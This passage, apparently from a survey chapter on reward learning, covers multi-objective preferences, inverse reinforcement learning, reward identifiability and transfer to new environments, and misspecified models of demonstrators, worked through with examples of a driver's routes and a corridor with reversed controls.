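A dispute about whether a single number can express a goal underlies these methods. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) proposed in *Reward Is Enough* that maximising a reward is enough to produce the abilities that people associate with intelligence. They treated problems with several objectives as special cases that a general reward maximiser could also solve. Vamplew and colleagues (2022) argued in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* that a single number can't account for some aspects of intelligence in animals or machines, and that even where it can produce intelligent behaviour, using one carries too great a risk of unsafe or unethical conduct.

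Smith and colleagues make a similar case from human values. They argue that moral codes, legal systems and bodily needs all involve several objectives, with no agreed way to weigh one against another. They also argue that one objective can limit how an agent pursues another. An agent told only to make people happy might confine them in comfort, but a separate objective for people's autonomy would count against that.

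A commenter on their post replied that if $V$ is the list of scores and $S$ is the rule that combines them, then the agent is maximising the single objective $S(V)$. This is right for any fixed and complete rule, including the lower-score rule and weighted sums. Adding autonomy as an objective therefore protects people only if the rule gives it enough influence. The commenter still saw two advantages in keeping the scores separate. A person can inspect $V$ and can change $S$ while the agent is running. These advantages are practical and don't show that a single number can't express a goal.

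Smith and colleagues acknowledge problems with their own approach. Somebody has to put the objectives on comparable scales, or one will dominate the rest. More objectives can combine in more ways, which may make an agent harder to predict. A cautious agent with many objectives might do nothing because every action does badly on at least one of them.

A deeper argument against the single number is that people may have no complete ranking for it to represent. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) traces this argument through decision theory. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that a person's preferences fit a single utility scale if they satisfy certain axioms. One axiom, completeness, requires that for any two options the person either prefers one or finds them equally good. Robert Aumann argued in 1962 that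 a rational person may be unable to choose. Later theorists dropped completeness and represented preferences by a list of utilities, where a person clearly prefers one option only when it dominates the other.

The commenter's reply doesn't answer this argument, because there is no agreed $S$ for the agent to maximise. But an agent still has to act. If the driver can't rank the motorway against the river road, her car must take one of them, and any rule it uses to choose will go beyond her preferences.

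### Letting people answer "neither"

Methods that learn from comparisons usually discard the pairs that people can't rank. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, state the objectives' weights with each pair so that every pair has an answer. For example, a person might have to say which of two trips is better if speed counts for 70% and scenery for 30%. Mu and colleagues prove that a teacher who answers such questions can guide an agent to policies across the Pareto front. However, few people could reliably judge what a weight of 70% implies.

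Drago and colleagues instead keep the question simple and allow four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. Their model gives each answer a score and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. With $\delta$ for the list of differences between the two options on $d$ objectives, the scores are

$$h_{\text{first}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \delta_i, \qquad h_{\text{second}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \delta_i, \qquad h_{\text{equal}} = \alpha, \qquad h_{\text{neither}} = \gamma\sqrt{d}\,\operatorname{sd}(\delta) + \beta.$$

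The standard deviation, $\operatorname{sd}(\delta)$, is large when the objectives strongly favour different options. The parameter $\gamma$ measures the person's sensitivity to this conflict, while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure their general tendency to call options equal or incomparable. Between the motorway and the country road, the differences are +6 and −4, so their sum is 2 and their standard deviation is 5. If $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the model assigns a probability of 86% to "incomparable" and 7% to a preference for the motorway.

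The paper proves that allowing the fourth answer, "incomparable", makes learning harder. With two or more objectives, no model that treats clear wins, ties and conflicts sensibly can have a convex loss for every answer. A convex loss has no misleading local low points, so simple methods can find its minimum. Suppose the first option in a pair is much faster and the second much more scenic, and the pair gradually changes until the reverse is true. "Incomparable" should be the most likely answer at both ends, but "equally good" should be the most likely halfway, where the two options are equal. The loss for "incomparable" should therefore be low at both ends and higher in the middle, which is impossible for a convex function. The paper's bound on the error of a solution at a local low point includes a term that grows with the share of incomparable pairs and doesn't vanish with more data.

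Another theorem assumes this model, utilities that are weighted sums of known features, and a sufficiently varied set of comparisons. Under these assumptions, the answers always determine the sum of the person's objectives. With two objectives, they also determine each one, apart from which is which and how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the answers equally well.

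The damage to the agent's behaviour is more limited. A policy that maximises the unweighted sum of the learned objectives also maximises the sum of the true ones. With two objectives, every policy that is optimal under the learned reward for some positive weights is also Pareto-optimal under the person's true objectives. With three or more, this is guaranteed only for weights that are close to equal, though for exactly three there is a weaker, approximate guarantee for weights further from equal. None of these results guarantees finding the whole Pareto front.

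The damage to readability is greater, because if an agent learns three objectives from such comparisons, what looks like "safety" may be a blend of safety, speed and comfort. More comparisons of the same kind would not reveal this. Asking people to compare trips on one named objective at a time would give the missing information, but somebody has to know which objectives to name.

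## When a learned reward carries over to new situations

Supporters of IOC expect a learned reward to be most useful in situations the demonstrations didn't cover. They reason that a person's goal stays the same when the environment changes, so an agent that has recovered the goal can use it to plan good behavior in a new environment. Most experiments so far barely test this. For example, Ziebart and colleagues trained and tested their taxi model on the streets of the same city.

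We can often reasonably assume that the goal stays fixed. A driver who moves to another town probably still dislikes passing schools, although she might care less about saving time when she is on holiday. The assumption that the algorithm has recovered her goal is much more doubtful.

### The driver on a new map

Suppose the driver moves to a town with two routes to the shop. One takes 15 minutes and passes a school, and the other takes 30 minutes and passes none. Her ten trips in the old town gave weights of −0.139 per minute and −2.485 per school, so the school route has a reward of −4.56 and the longer route −4.16. The maximum entropy model then predicts that she will avoid the school on

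$$\frac{e^{-4.16}}{e^{-4.16} + e^{-4.56}} \approx 60\%$$

of her trips. If the longer route took 35 minutes, the figure would be 43%.

A policy copied from her old trips predicts nothing in the new town, because it consists of turns at junctions that don't exist there. A network trained on her camera images would still produce a steering angle at every junction, but we have no reason to expect those angles to lead to the shop.

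The 60% prediction is only as accurate as the weights, which were learned from routes that differed by at most 10 minutes. If she was actually avoiding the speed bumps on route A, and there are none by the new school, the prediction falls to 11%. Still, minutes and schools mean the same thing in both towns, whereas a more flexible reward can fit the demonstrations perfectly and be useless anywhere else.

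### Rewards that no demonstration can separate

Identifiability is the extent to which the available behaviour determines the reward. Some ambiguity is harmless. In a task that never ends, for instance, adding the same number to every reward raises the value of every policy equally, so the best policy stays the same.

Another kind of ambiguity, called potential shaping, causes more trouble. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, its potential, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

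$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along a trajectory, each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so nearly everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Every policy that starts in $s_0$ therefore gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. As Fu and colleagues recount, Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999, and also proved that, unless the dynamics are known in advance, these are the only additions to a reward that are sure to leave the optimal policy unchanged.

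More demonstrations in the same environment can't distinguish $r$ from $\hat r$, because both rewards produce the same behaviour. Under the maximum entropy model, the demonstrator's occasional mistakes don't help either. When actions have deterministic outcomes, shaping multiplies the weight of every trajectory from $s_0$ by the same factor, $e^{-\Phi(s_0)}$, and dividing by the partition function cancels this factor.

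Shaping would remain harmless in a new environment if the agent always used the potential of the state it actually reached. But many algorithms learn a reward for each state and action, without the next state. If action $a$ in state $s$ always leads to $T(s,a)$, such an algorithm may learn

$$\hat r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(T(s,a)) - \Phi(s),$$

which contains a record of where the action led during the demonstrations. Once the action leads somewhere else, the potentials no longer cancel.

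### A corridor with reversed controls

For example, an agent might move along a corridor of five squares using two buttons, left and right. The goal is at the left end, and the demonstrator presses left until she reaches it.

One explanation is that she wants to reach the goal, with a reward of −1 for every press until she gets there. Another is that she likes the left button, with a reward of 0 for pressing left and −2 for pressing right. Under either reward, the best policy is to press left in every square.

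The two rewards are shaped versions of each other. Let the potential of a square be minus its distance $d$ from the goal, with no discounting. Shaping the goal reward then gives

$$\text{left: } -1 - (d-1) + d = 0, \qquad \text{right: } -1 - (d+1) + d = -2.$$

(In the last square on the right, the right button has no effect and scores −1, which is still worse than pressing left.)

Suppose somebody reverses the controls, so that the left button moves the agent right. An agent with the goal reward switches to the right button and reaches the goal. An agent with the button reward keeps pressing left and gets stuck against the far wall, while still earning the maximum reward. A cloned policy would also press left, so inferring the button reward has no advantage over cloning here.

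### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu and colleagues address this by making the learned reward depend only on the state. In the corridor, such a reward can be higher for reaching the goal square but not for pressing a particular button.

They prove that a learned reward carries over to new situations under certain conditions. Suppose the true reward and the learned reward both depend only on the state, and both explain a maximum entropy demonstrator's behaviour. Their difference must then have the shaping form $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[f(s')] - f(s)$ for some function $f$. Since neither reward depends on the action, their difference can't either, so $f$ must have the same value at every state the agent can reach from $s$ in one step.

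In the corridor, the agent can move from square 3 to square 2 or square 4, which links those two squares and means $f$ is equal in them. Squares 1 and 3 are linked in the same way because the agent can reach both from square 2, and squares 3 and 5 are linked because it can reach both from square 4. From square 5 the agent can move to square 4 or stay put against the wall, which links squares 4 and 5. All five values are therefore equal, so the learned reward differs from the true one only by a constant and stays correct however the controls change. The proof requires every pair of states to be connected by a chain of such links, a condition that Fu and colleagues call decomposability.

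They also show that if the true reward depends only on the state, a reward that depends on the action can't be right under all dynamics. If both buttons moved the agent to the same square, someone who cared only about squares wouldn't mind which one she pressed, but the button reward would still be higher for left.

One test of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning used small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where any action in one state earned a reward of 1. When the learned reward depended only on the state, it matched the true reward up to a constant. An agent trained on that reward still behaved optimally after the transitions were replaced with new random ones. An agent trained on a learned reward that also depended on actions did only slightly better than a random policy.

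A second test was more like the corridor. A point had to reach a target in a small maze, where the open path went around the left side of a wall during the demonstrations and around the right side afterwards. Only adversarial IRL with a state-only reward consistently got the point to the target. Rewards that included actions encouraged the agent to repeat the old path, which was now blocked.

The last test changed the agent's body. A simulated four-legged robot, called the ant, learned to run forwards, and then the researchers shrank and disabled two of its front legs. Trained on the state-only reward, the disabled ant turned to face forwards and crawled with its hind legs, scoring 130.3. A policy that GAIL copied from the healthy ant scored −58.8 and failed to move forwards. The learned reward therefore captured enough of the goal to produce a new gait, but an ant trained on the true reward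 scored much higher, at 315.5.

A state-only reward also can't express preferences about actions, such as a passenger's dislike of hard braking. On the ordinary benchmark with the two-legged runner, where nothing changed after the demonstrations, adversarial IRL scored 1,839.8 with actions in the reward and 891.9 without them. An engineer who wants the reward to transfer has to know which parts of the goal depend only on states, and can't determine that from the demonstrations.

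### Averaging over the rewards that fit

If an engineer can't justify such a restriction, the agent still has to act on some reward. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) covers the case where the agent has only the demonstrations and a model of how the demonstrator chooses. Many methods arbitrarily pick one reward that fits the demonstrations, which works only by luck. Others plan for the worst reward that fits, which can make an agent too cautious. Lazzati and Metelli prefer the policy with the smallest average loss over the rewards that fit.

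This turns out to require only one reward. A policy's value is a sum of rewards, so its average value over many rewards equals its value under the average reward:

$$\int w(r)\,V^{\pi}(r)\,dr = V^{\pi}\left(\int w(r)\,r\,dr\right).$$

Here $w(r)$ is the weight given to each reward $r$. Dividing the integral on the right by the total weight gives the average reward, or centroid, which an agent can plan with in the usual way.

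The result depends on which rewards go into the average, because infinitely many rewards fit the demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli prove that counting all rewards between −1 and 1 equally can favour some policies over others before anyone has seen a demonstration. They therefore limit how much states and actions can be worth, rather than the rewards themselves, in a way that favours no policy in the original environment.

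With this choice, the centroid has a simple formula. For a demonstrator who always takes the best action, it gives 1 to her action in each state she visited and 0 to the alternatives. For a maximum entropy demonstrator who may visit every state, it is

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a \mid s),$$

the same reward that unrestricted adversarial IRL learns.

An agent can estimate these centroids from demonstrations alone. If the demonstrator always takes the best action and visits 10 states, each of which appears in at least a fifth of sufficiently long demonstrations, then 27 such demonstrations are enough to recover the centroid exactly with 95% confidence. Planning with the exact centroid in the original environment is guaranteed to be optimal under the true reward.

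In the corridor, though, the centroid is a reward for pressing left. In their simulations, Lazzati and Metelli recorded an expert moving right for a few squares on a 10-by-10 grid and then stopping. They then moved the agent to a grid where every arrow button worked in reverse. The agent tried to repeat the expert's button presses, much like a policy designed to imitate them. This is the right behaviour if the expert cared about which buttons she pressed, but not if she was trying to reach a particular square.

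Averaging gives this answer because it treats a preference for pressing particular buttons as no less plausible than a preference for reaching particular places. People are usually trying to get somewhere, but the method deliberately leaves out this knowledge about them. High-level features are one way to put it back, because a reward that can depend only on travel time and schools cannot favour turning the steering wheel for its own sake.

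### Watching in more than one environment

Watching the same person in a different environment can also remove the ambiguity. If she presses left in the normal corridor and right in the reversed one, a preference for the left button no longer explains her choices.

More generally, a wrong reward $r'$ survives only if shaping can explain its difference from the true reward in both environments. With transitions $T_1$ in one and $T_2$ in the other, this requires functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ such that, for every state and action,

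$$r'(s,a) - r(s,a) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{T_1}[f_1(s')] - f_1(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{T_2}[f_2(s')] - f_2(s).$$

For the corridor with normal and reversed controls, the only solutions are constants. So if the maximum entropy model is right, an observer who knows how often she presses each button in every square of both corridors can determine her reward up to a constant, without assuming that it depends only on the state.

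Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) studied the general conditions under which a learned reward carries over to new situations in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) report in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this and related work shows two environments can be enough if they differ sufficiently and the demonstrator's policy is known.

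Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave conditions for transfer in the more realistic case where the observer has only demonstrations. In each environment, some changes to the reward cannot be identified from demonstrations, and the angles between two environments' sets of such changes measure how much the environments differ. A reward learned in one environment carries over to another only if the demonstrations determine enough of the parts of the reward that matter in the new one.

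When two environments leave exactly the same changes to the reward undetermined, a reward learned in one works perfectly in the other, but watching the demonstrator in both reveals no more about the reward than watching in one. When they leave very different changes undetermined, watching in both reveals a great deal more, but a reward learned in only one is likely to fail in the other.

### Choosing where to watch

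Demonstrations take people's time, so it matters which environments an engineer picks. Villin and colleagues consider a learner that can choose environments from a fixed set. A robotics lab, for instance, can change an object's weight or friction more cheaply than it can pay a skilled operator for another demonstration.

Their method measures how sensitive the demonstrator's behaviour is to each change in the reward weights. When the driver chooses between a route that passes a school and one that doesn't, a trip's information about the school weight is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that she avoids the school. With a 15-minute detour, $p$ is 60% and the information is 0.24. In a town where the detour takes an hour, she would almost never avoid the school, and the information falls to about 0.003, which is about 80 times less.

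For several weights at once, a matrix $\mathcal{H}_P$ records the information from environment $P$, and $\mathcal{H}_k$ adds up the information from the $k$ rounds of demonstrations so far. The gain from watching in $P$ is

$$g_k(P) = \max_v \frac{v^\top \mathcal{H}_P\, v}{v^\top \mathcal{H}_k\, v},$$

where $v$ ranges over the changes to the weights that the available environments can reveal. The gain is large when behaviour in $P$ depends strongly on something that the earlier demonstrations left vague. This is also where the current reward is most likely to produce bad behaviour, so the same number shows where transfer is weakest and where to watch next.

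The matrices depend on the true weights, so the learner needs a rough estimate of these before it can compute the gains. The method therefore has two phases:

1. Watch the demonstrator in each environment in turn until the estimate of the weights is reliable.
2. From then on, choose the environment with the largest estimated gain, watch a batch of demonstrations there, refit the weights and repeat.

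If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the warm-up in the first step takes no more than half the rounds, the loss in the worst environment of the set is at most of the order of

$$\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{n\,m},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. There are $n$ rounds of $m$ demonstrations each, with $m$ below a certain limit. The number of independent changes to the weights that the environments can reveal is $d_U$, and $d_\star$ is a similar quantity that also allows for noise in the demonstrations. Doubling the number of rounds roughly halves the bound, and the number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up.

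For an environment outside the set, the bound has an extra term. This term measures how much behaviour there depends on changes to the reward that none of the available environments reveals. More demonstrations in those environments can't reduce it, so the engineer would have to add a different environment.

Villin and colleagues tested the method with simulated demonstrators in random environments of 20 states and 5 actions. The learner could watch demonstrators in ten environments and saw 100 demonstrations in total. The table shows the loss, multiplied by 100, in the worst of 1,000 new environments, and lower is better. In one kind of training set, all the environments differed from each other to a similar degree, while in the other, some were similar and others very different.

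| Method | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy cloned in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

A reward learned in a single environment transferred worse than a cloned policy. This is strong evidence that inferring a reward is not enough by itself to make behaviour carry over. But the learner had a separate weight for every combination of state and action and no high-level features to narrow the choice, so nothing limited how much shaping the learned reward could contain. A reward built from a few meaningful features might have done much better.

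Actively choosing environments helped most when they varied unevenly. When they varied evenly, taking each in turn did nearly as well. When they were all equivalent, every method performed about the same, including those that copied the expert.

In another test, the learner chose from 100 random mazes of 49 squares with three possible goals. The version without a warm-up, which the guarantee doesn't cover, needed 20 demonstrations to match what the learner achieved with 100 by taking the mazes in turn. The version with a warm-up, which used a third of the demonstrations, caught up after about 60.

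The learner often chose unsolvable mazes. When walls cut off every goal but left open space around the start, the simulated demonstrator wandered at random, which showed that she had no preference among the squares she could reach. A person might give up instead, and the learner would then draw the wrong conclusion, because it takes as given how consistently the demonstrator acts on her reward.

### Errors that travel with the reward

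Even if an engineer has chosen one of the rewards that fit, a limited number of demonstrations gives only an estimate of it. The usual procedure is to estimate the reward in the original environment and then plan with it in the new one as if the estimate were exact. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) proposes solving the estimation and planning problems together.

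They write each problem as an equation that the right answer satisfies exactly. Let $q_1$ be a function from which one can compute the reward, and $q_2$ the values of actions in the new environment. An estimate of $q_1$ will usually leave a remainder $b_1(q_1)$ in the equation for the original environment. If $q_1$ is wrong by $\Delta$, then apart from sampling error

$$b_1(q_1) = -(I - \gamma_1 P_1)\,\Delta,$$

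where $P_1$ averages over the next state and action in the original environment, and $I$ leaves a function unchanged. The usual procedure carries the error $\Delta$ into the reward, and from there into every plan. Solving the equations together in effect adds a correction to the equation for the new environment. Writing $A$ for the step that turns $q_1$ into a reward, the correction is

$$A\,(I - \gamma_1 P_1)^{-1}\, b_1(q_1) = -A\,\Delta,$$

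which cancels the error in the reward.

Only errors from fitting the equation imperfectly cancel. Errors in the estimate of $P_1$ remain because the correction relies on that estimate. Hao and colleagues prove bounds for both procedures in which the squared error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data from each environment. They don't claim that the coupled method is better for every dataset.

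They tested the method on a simulator of patients with sepsis, with 128 states and 8 treatment combinations. It learned from 2,500 expert episodes in the original version and 25,000 ordinary episodes in a version where patients responded differently. At the lowest randomness setting for the final policy, solving the problems together cut the squared error in the predicted values of states from 83.38 to 6.74. But the policy made nearly the same decisions, and the total reward it lost compared with the best possible policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. At the other two settings, this loss fell by about 4% and 1%.

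It also doesn't address the ambiguity in the corridor. Resolving that requires someone to specify part of the reward in advance, which the researchers did by assuming they knew the reward for giving no treatment in every state. If that assumption is wrong, more accurate estimation will only produce a more precise estimate of the wrong reward.

### New starting points and goals

A learned reward can also fail when the environment's dynamics stay the same and only the agent's starting position changes. *BC-IRL* illustrates this with a task in which a point must reach the centre of a square. Four demonstrations approached the centre from different directions, and adversarial IRL learned an X-shaped reward that was high along the four paths and uniformly low between them. An agent that started between the paths therefore had no reward differences nearby to guide it towards the centre.

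BC-IRL learned a reward that rose smoothly towards the centre from all sides. BC-IRL evaluates a reward by the policy the agent learns from it. The agent explores while learning that policy, so a reward can do well only if it also guides the agent from states the demonstrations never visited.

With new starting points, agents trained on the BC-IRL reward finished at an average squared distance of 0.04 from the goal, compared with 0.53 for adversarial IRL and 0.36 for exact maximum entropy. But the X-shaped reward was still highest near the centre, and an agent trained on it for three times as long got to within 0.08. Much of the failure was therefore in the search for good behaviour, and a learned reward has to make that behaviour possible to find as well as define it.

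A harder test used a simulated robot arm with seven joints. The arm received 100 demonstrations of reaching for points inside a cube with sides of 0.2 metres, then had to reach for points in larger cubes. The table shows how often it succeeded.

| What carried over | 0.25 m cube | 0.4 m cube | 0.55 m cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL reward | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| Adversarial IRL reward | 96% | 94% | 34% |
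| BC-IRL policy | 94% | 70% | 48% |
| GAIL policy | 88% | 58% | 37% |
| Cloned policy | 86% | 56% | 35% |

The demonstrations covered only about 5% of the largest cube. In that cube, the BC-IRL reward led to success about twice as often as cloning, while the adversarial reward did no better than cloning. With only five demonstrations, the BC-IRL reward still led to success every time in the 0.4-metre cube. In the largest cube, having fewer demonstrations lowered its success rate, to 70% with 50, 56% with 25 and 69% with five.

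The comparison favours rewards in one respect, because an arm that received a reward trained a new policy in the larger cube, whereas the copied policies had to work there without practice. The ability to train again is a real advantage of having a reward, since a cloned policy gives an agent no objective to train on, but it helps only where the agent can practise safely or in a good simulator.

The results were also less clear in a version of the point task with an obstacle. From new starting points, agents trained on the BC-IRL reward finished at an average squared distance of 0.79 from the goal (standard error 0.65), compared with 0.83 for exact maximum entropy. A hand-written reward for arrival alone didn't get the agent any closer to the goal. A hand-written reward for moving closer worked better than the learned one, so an engineer who could define progress on this task didn't need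 to learn a reward from demonstrations.

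## What must be assumed about the demonstrator

Every method described so far assumes something about how a demonstrator's reward turns into actions, and most assume that she picks the best option, or at least picks better options more often. If the assumption is wrong, the inferred reward can be wrong too, and more demonstrations of the same kind won't correct it.

Suppose the driver's neighbour makes the same trip to the shop. Over ten trips he takes route B seven times and route C three times. He never takes route A, the 20-minute route past the school, because he doesn't know it exists. The maximum entropy model treats his trips as choices among all three routes, so the best-fitting weight for a school is minus infinity. A car with that reward would never take A, although the neighbour might be glad to save the 5 minutes. If an engineer restricts the model's options to B and C, the neighbour's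 trips provide no evidence about the weight for a school.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan showed in 2020 that such errors about a person's options can be catastrophic, according to Skalse and Abate (2024) in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*.

### The usual demonstrator models

In an earlier paper, Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the assumption about the demonstrator as a function $f$ that turns a reward into a policy. Her actual behaviour comes from some function $g$ and her true reward $R^*$. The algorithm observes the resulting policy and settles on a reward $\hat R$ that would produce the same policy under its own assumption:

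$$f(\hat R) = g(R^*).$$

If $f$ and $g$ differ, the model is misspecified. Most algorithms use one of three models. We write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting perfectly afterwards.

- **Optimality.** The demonstrator takes only actions with the highest $Q^*$.
- **Boltzmann rationality.** She takes each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$. At $\beta = 0$ she acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows she takes the best action more and more reliably.
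- **Maximum causal entropy.** She maximises $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\left(R + \alpha H\right)\right]$, where $H$ is the entropy of her choice at each step and $\alpha$ sets how much variety counts. This extends the maximum entropy model to actions with random outcomes.

The last two models make the same predictions for a single choice between routes but different predictions over several steps, because the causal entropy model gives extra value to a junction with many good roads leading out of it.

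Both treat mistakes as noise, but people also make the same mistake repeatedly. If the neighbour overlooks route A ten times out of ten, a noisy-choice model will infer a firm preference against it. Some researchers therefore build in a particular bias, which works if they have thought of the right one. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, for example, inferred people's preferences together with biases such as planning only a few steps ahead.

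### Rational, perverse or following a rule

In 2018, Mindermann and Armstrong argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a person's biases can't be learned from the same behaviour as their reward without further assumptions. They divide a person into a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward into a policy and so contains all the person's rationality and bias. They also assume that the observer knows the environment and the person's complete policy $\pi$, so no further observation could help. The observer then has to pick the true pair $(p, R)$ from all those with $p(R) = \pi$. The argument has four premises.

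1. Behaviour rules out no reward. For any $R$ at all, some planner produces $\pi$ from it, if only the planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward is.
2. Reversing both parts changes nothing. Define the planner $-p$ as the one that does with any reward what $p$ does with its negative. Then $(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$, so a person who pursues $R$ behaves exactly like one who wants the opposite and always gets it wrong.
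3. Simplicity doesn't single out the true pair. Mindermann and Armstrong measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes something. Applying $p$ to $R$ yields $\pi$, so no pair can be much simpler than $\pi$ itself. But some absurd pairs need only a description of $\pi$ and a few more lines of code. One is the fixed planner with a reward of zero. Another is a planner that looks one step ahead, with a reward of 1 for whatever $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else. The reversed pair in the second premise needs only two extra minus signs.
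4. The pair that people would consider reasonable is more complex than these, because it has to record how strong each bias is and when it applies.

The neighbour's trips fit at least four descriptions of him, which call for different cars.

| Description | What he wants | How he chooses | What the car should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Short trips, no schools | Takes the best route | Avoid A |
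| Anti-rational | Long trips past schools | Takes the worst route | Take A |
| Rule-follower | Nothing | Follows a fixed rule | Anything |
| Uninformed | Short trips | Takes the best route he knows | Take A |

Watching the driver in other towns removes some of the ambiguity that remains even with a perfect demonstrator, but it can't distinguish between the first two rows, because the rational and the anti-rational driver behave alike everywhere. Choosing wrongly between them may lead to a large loss. If no reward can be ruled out, then for any policy there is some reward under which the agent's loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

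The first two premises are simple to prove and hard to dispute. The third depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest description. Mindermann and Armstrong assume a language that expresses operations such as negation briefly, which seems fair.

The fourth premise is only a conjecture, supported by examples such as anchoring, a bias in which irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of people's social security numbers, change how much they will pay for goods. A correct planner would have to account for how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People's judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and the order of questions can change how people describe their values. But the argument holds without this premise. If the true pair were as simple as the absurd ones,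 we still couldn't use simplicity to distinguish it from its reversal.

We are confident that the neighbour isn't anti-rational because of what we already believe about people. Neither his trips nor a preference for short explanations justifies that confidence. Rane and colleagues also had to supply such a belief, by specifying in their method which misunderstanding a walker might have.

### Harmless errors

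Any practical algorithm therefore has to assume a planner, and the assumption will be at least slightly wrong. Some errors do no harm, and Skalse and Abate worked out which ones still lead to a reward that ranks all policies correctly, and which lead to a reward that at least has the correct optimal policies.

| Assumed model | Ranking of all policies survives | Best policies survive |
|---|---|---|
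| Optimality | No error | No error |
| Boltzmann | Wrong $\beta$ | Any error, if she takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often |
| Maximum causal entropy | Wrong $\alpha$ | A wider class with no simple description |

A wrong $\beta$ is harmless because it only rescales the reward, so a school still equals 18 minutes.

As the last column shows, the Boltzmann model tolerates almost any kind of mistake, provided that the driver still takes the best turn at each junction more often than any other. The neighbour doesn't meet this condition, because if he doesn't mind schools, he never takes his best route.

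However, a learned reward that gives the best policy in one place may not transfer to another. Route B is the driver's best route whether passing a school is as bad for her as 6 extra minutes of driving or 18, so learning 6 when the truth is 18 does no harm on her old streets. In the town where avoiding the school takes 15 extra minutes, the same mistake sends the car past the school when she would have avoided it.

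### Small errors with large effects

None of the standard models of the demonstrator is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition dynamics. In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that nearly correct versions of these would still give a similar reward. They later proved that this is not guaranteed.

To show this, Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. At 0.5 the rewards are roughly unrelated. If either the assumed discount factor or the assumed dynamics differ at all from the true ones, no error below 0.5 can be guaranteed in any environment where actions matter.

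The cause is potential shaping. Suppose the driver can go straight to the shop or stop at a petrol station on the way, and the algorithm assumes a discount factor of 0.99. We can change her true reward by adding 990 for arriving at the petrol station and subtracting 1,000 for leaving it one step later. The changes cancel, since $990 - 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 0$, so the algorithm can't reject the altered reward. But if her true discount factor is 0.98, the stop gains $990 - 0.98 \times 1{,}000 = 10$ points, perhaps enough to make the car take a pointless detour. A smaller error in the discount factor can have the same effect if the amounts added and subtracted are larger.

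Errors about the dynamics work similarly. Suppose pressing "right" on a slippery grid moves the agent straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One reward gives 1 point for any of these moves. Another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. On dry ground, where the agent always moves straight, pressing "right" earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

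A third result is that if a model is continuous, as the Boltzmann and causal entropy models are, two demonstrators can behave almost identically while their rewards rank policies in opposite orders. For example, a driver with a weight of −0.001 per minute and one with +0.001 both care so little about time that they choose among the routes almost at random, though one dislikes long trips and the other likes them. Requiring larger rewards doesn't exclude such pairs, because a large shaping term can increase a reward's size without changing how it ranks policies.

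These results are worst cases. A single bad pair of rewards is enough to break a guarantee, and the theorems don't show how often an algorithm would find one. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the set of candidate rewards could remove many bad pairs, as long as the true reward stays in the set. High-level features limit the set in this way. A reward built only from minutes and schools cannot add 990 points at a petrol station, and the theorem about small differences in behaviour doesn't cover a set this narrow. But features don't protect against a large error in the demonstrator model. The neighbour's reward had only two weights, and one of them still went to minus infinity.

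*The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, an essay on this line of work, concludes that we should probably give up IRL if the error in the reward isn't roughly proportional to the error in the model, even though IRL can use far more data than methods that need people's ratings. The theorems show that this proportionality can't be guaranteed in general. It is still an open question whether it holds for short lists of meaningful features, which is the case that matters most for the claims about IOC.

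### Doing better than the demonstrator

In a post on the Alignment Forum, Christiano imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem and considers it wide open. His objection doesn't depend on small errors or scarce data.

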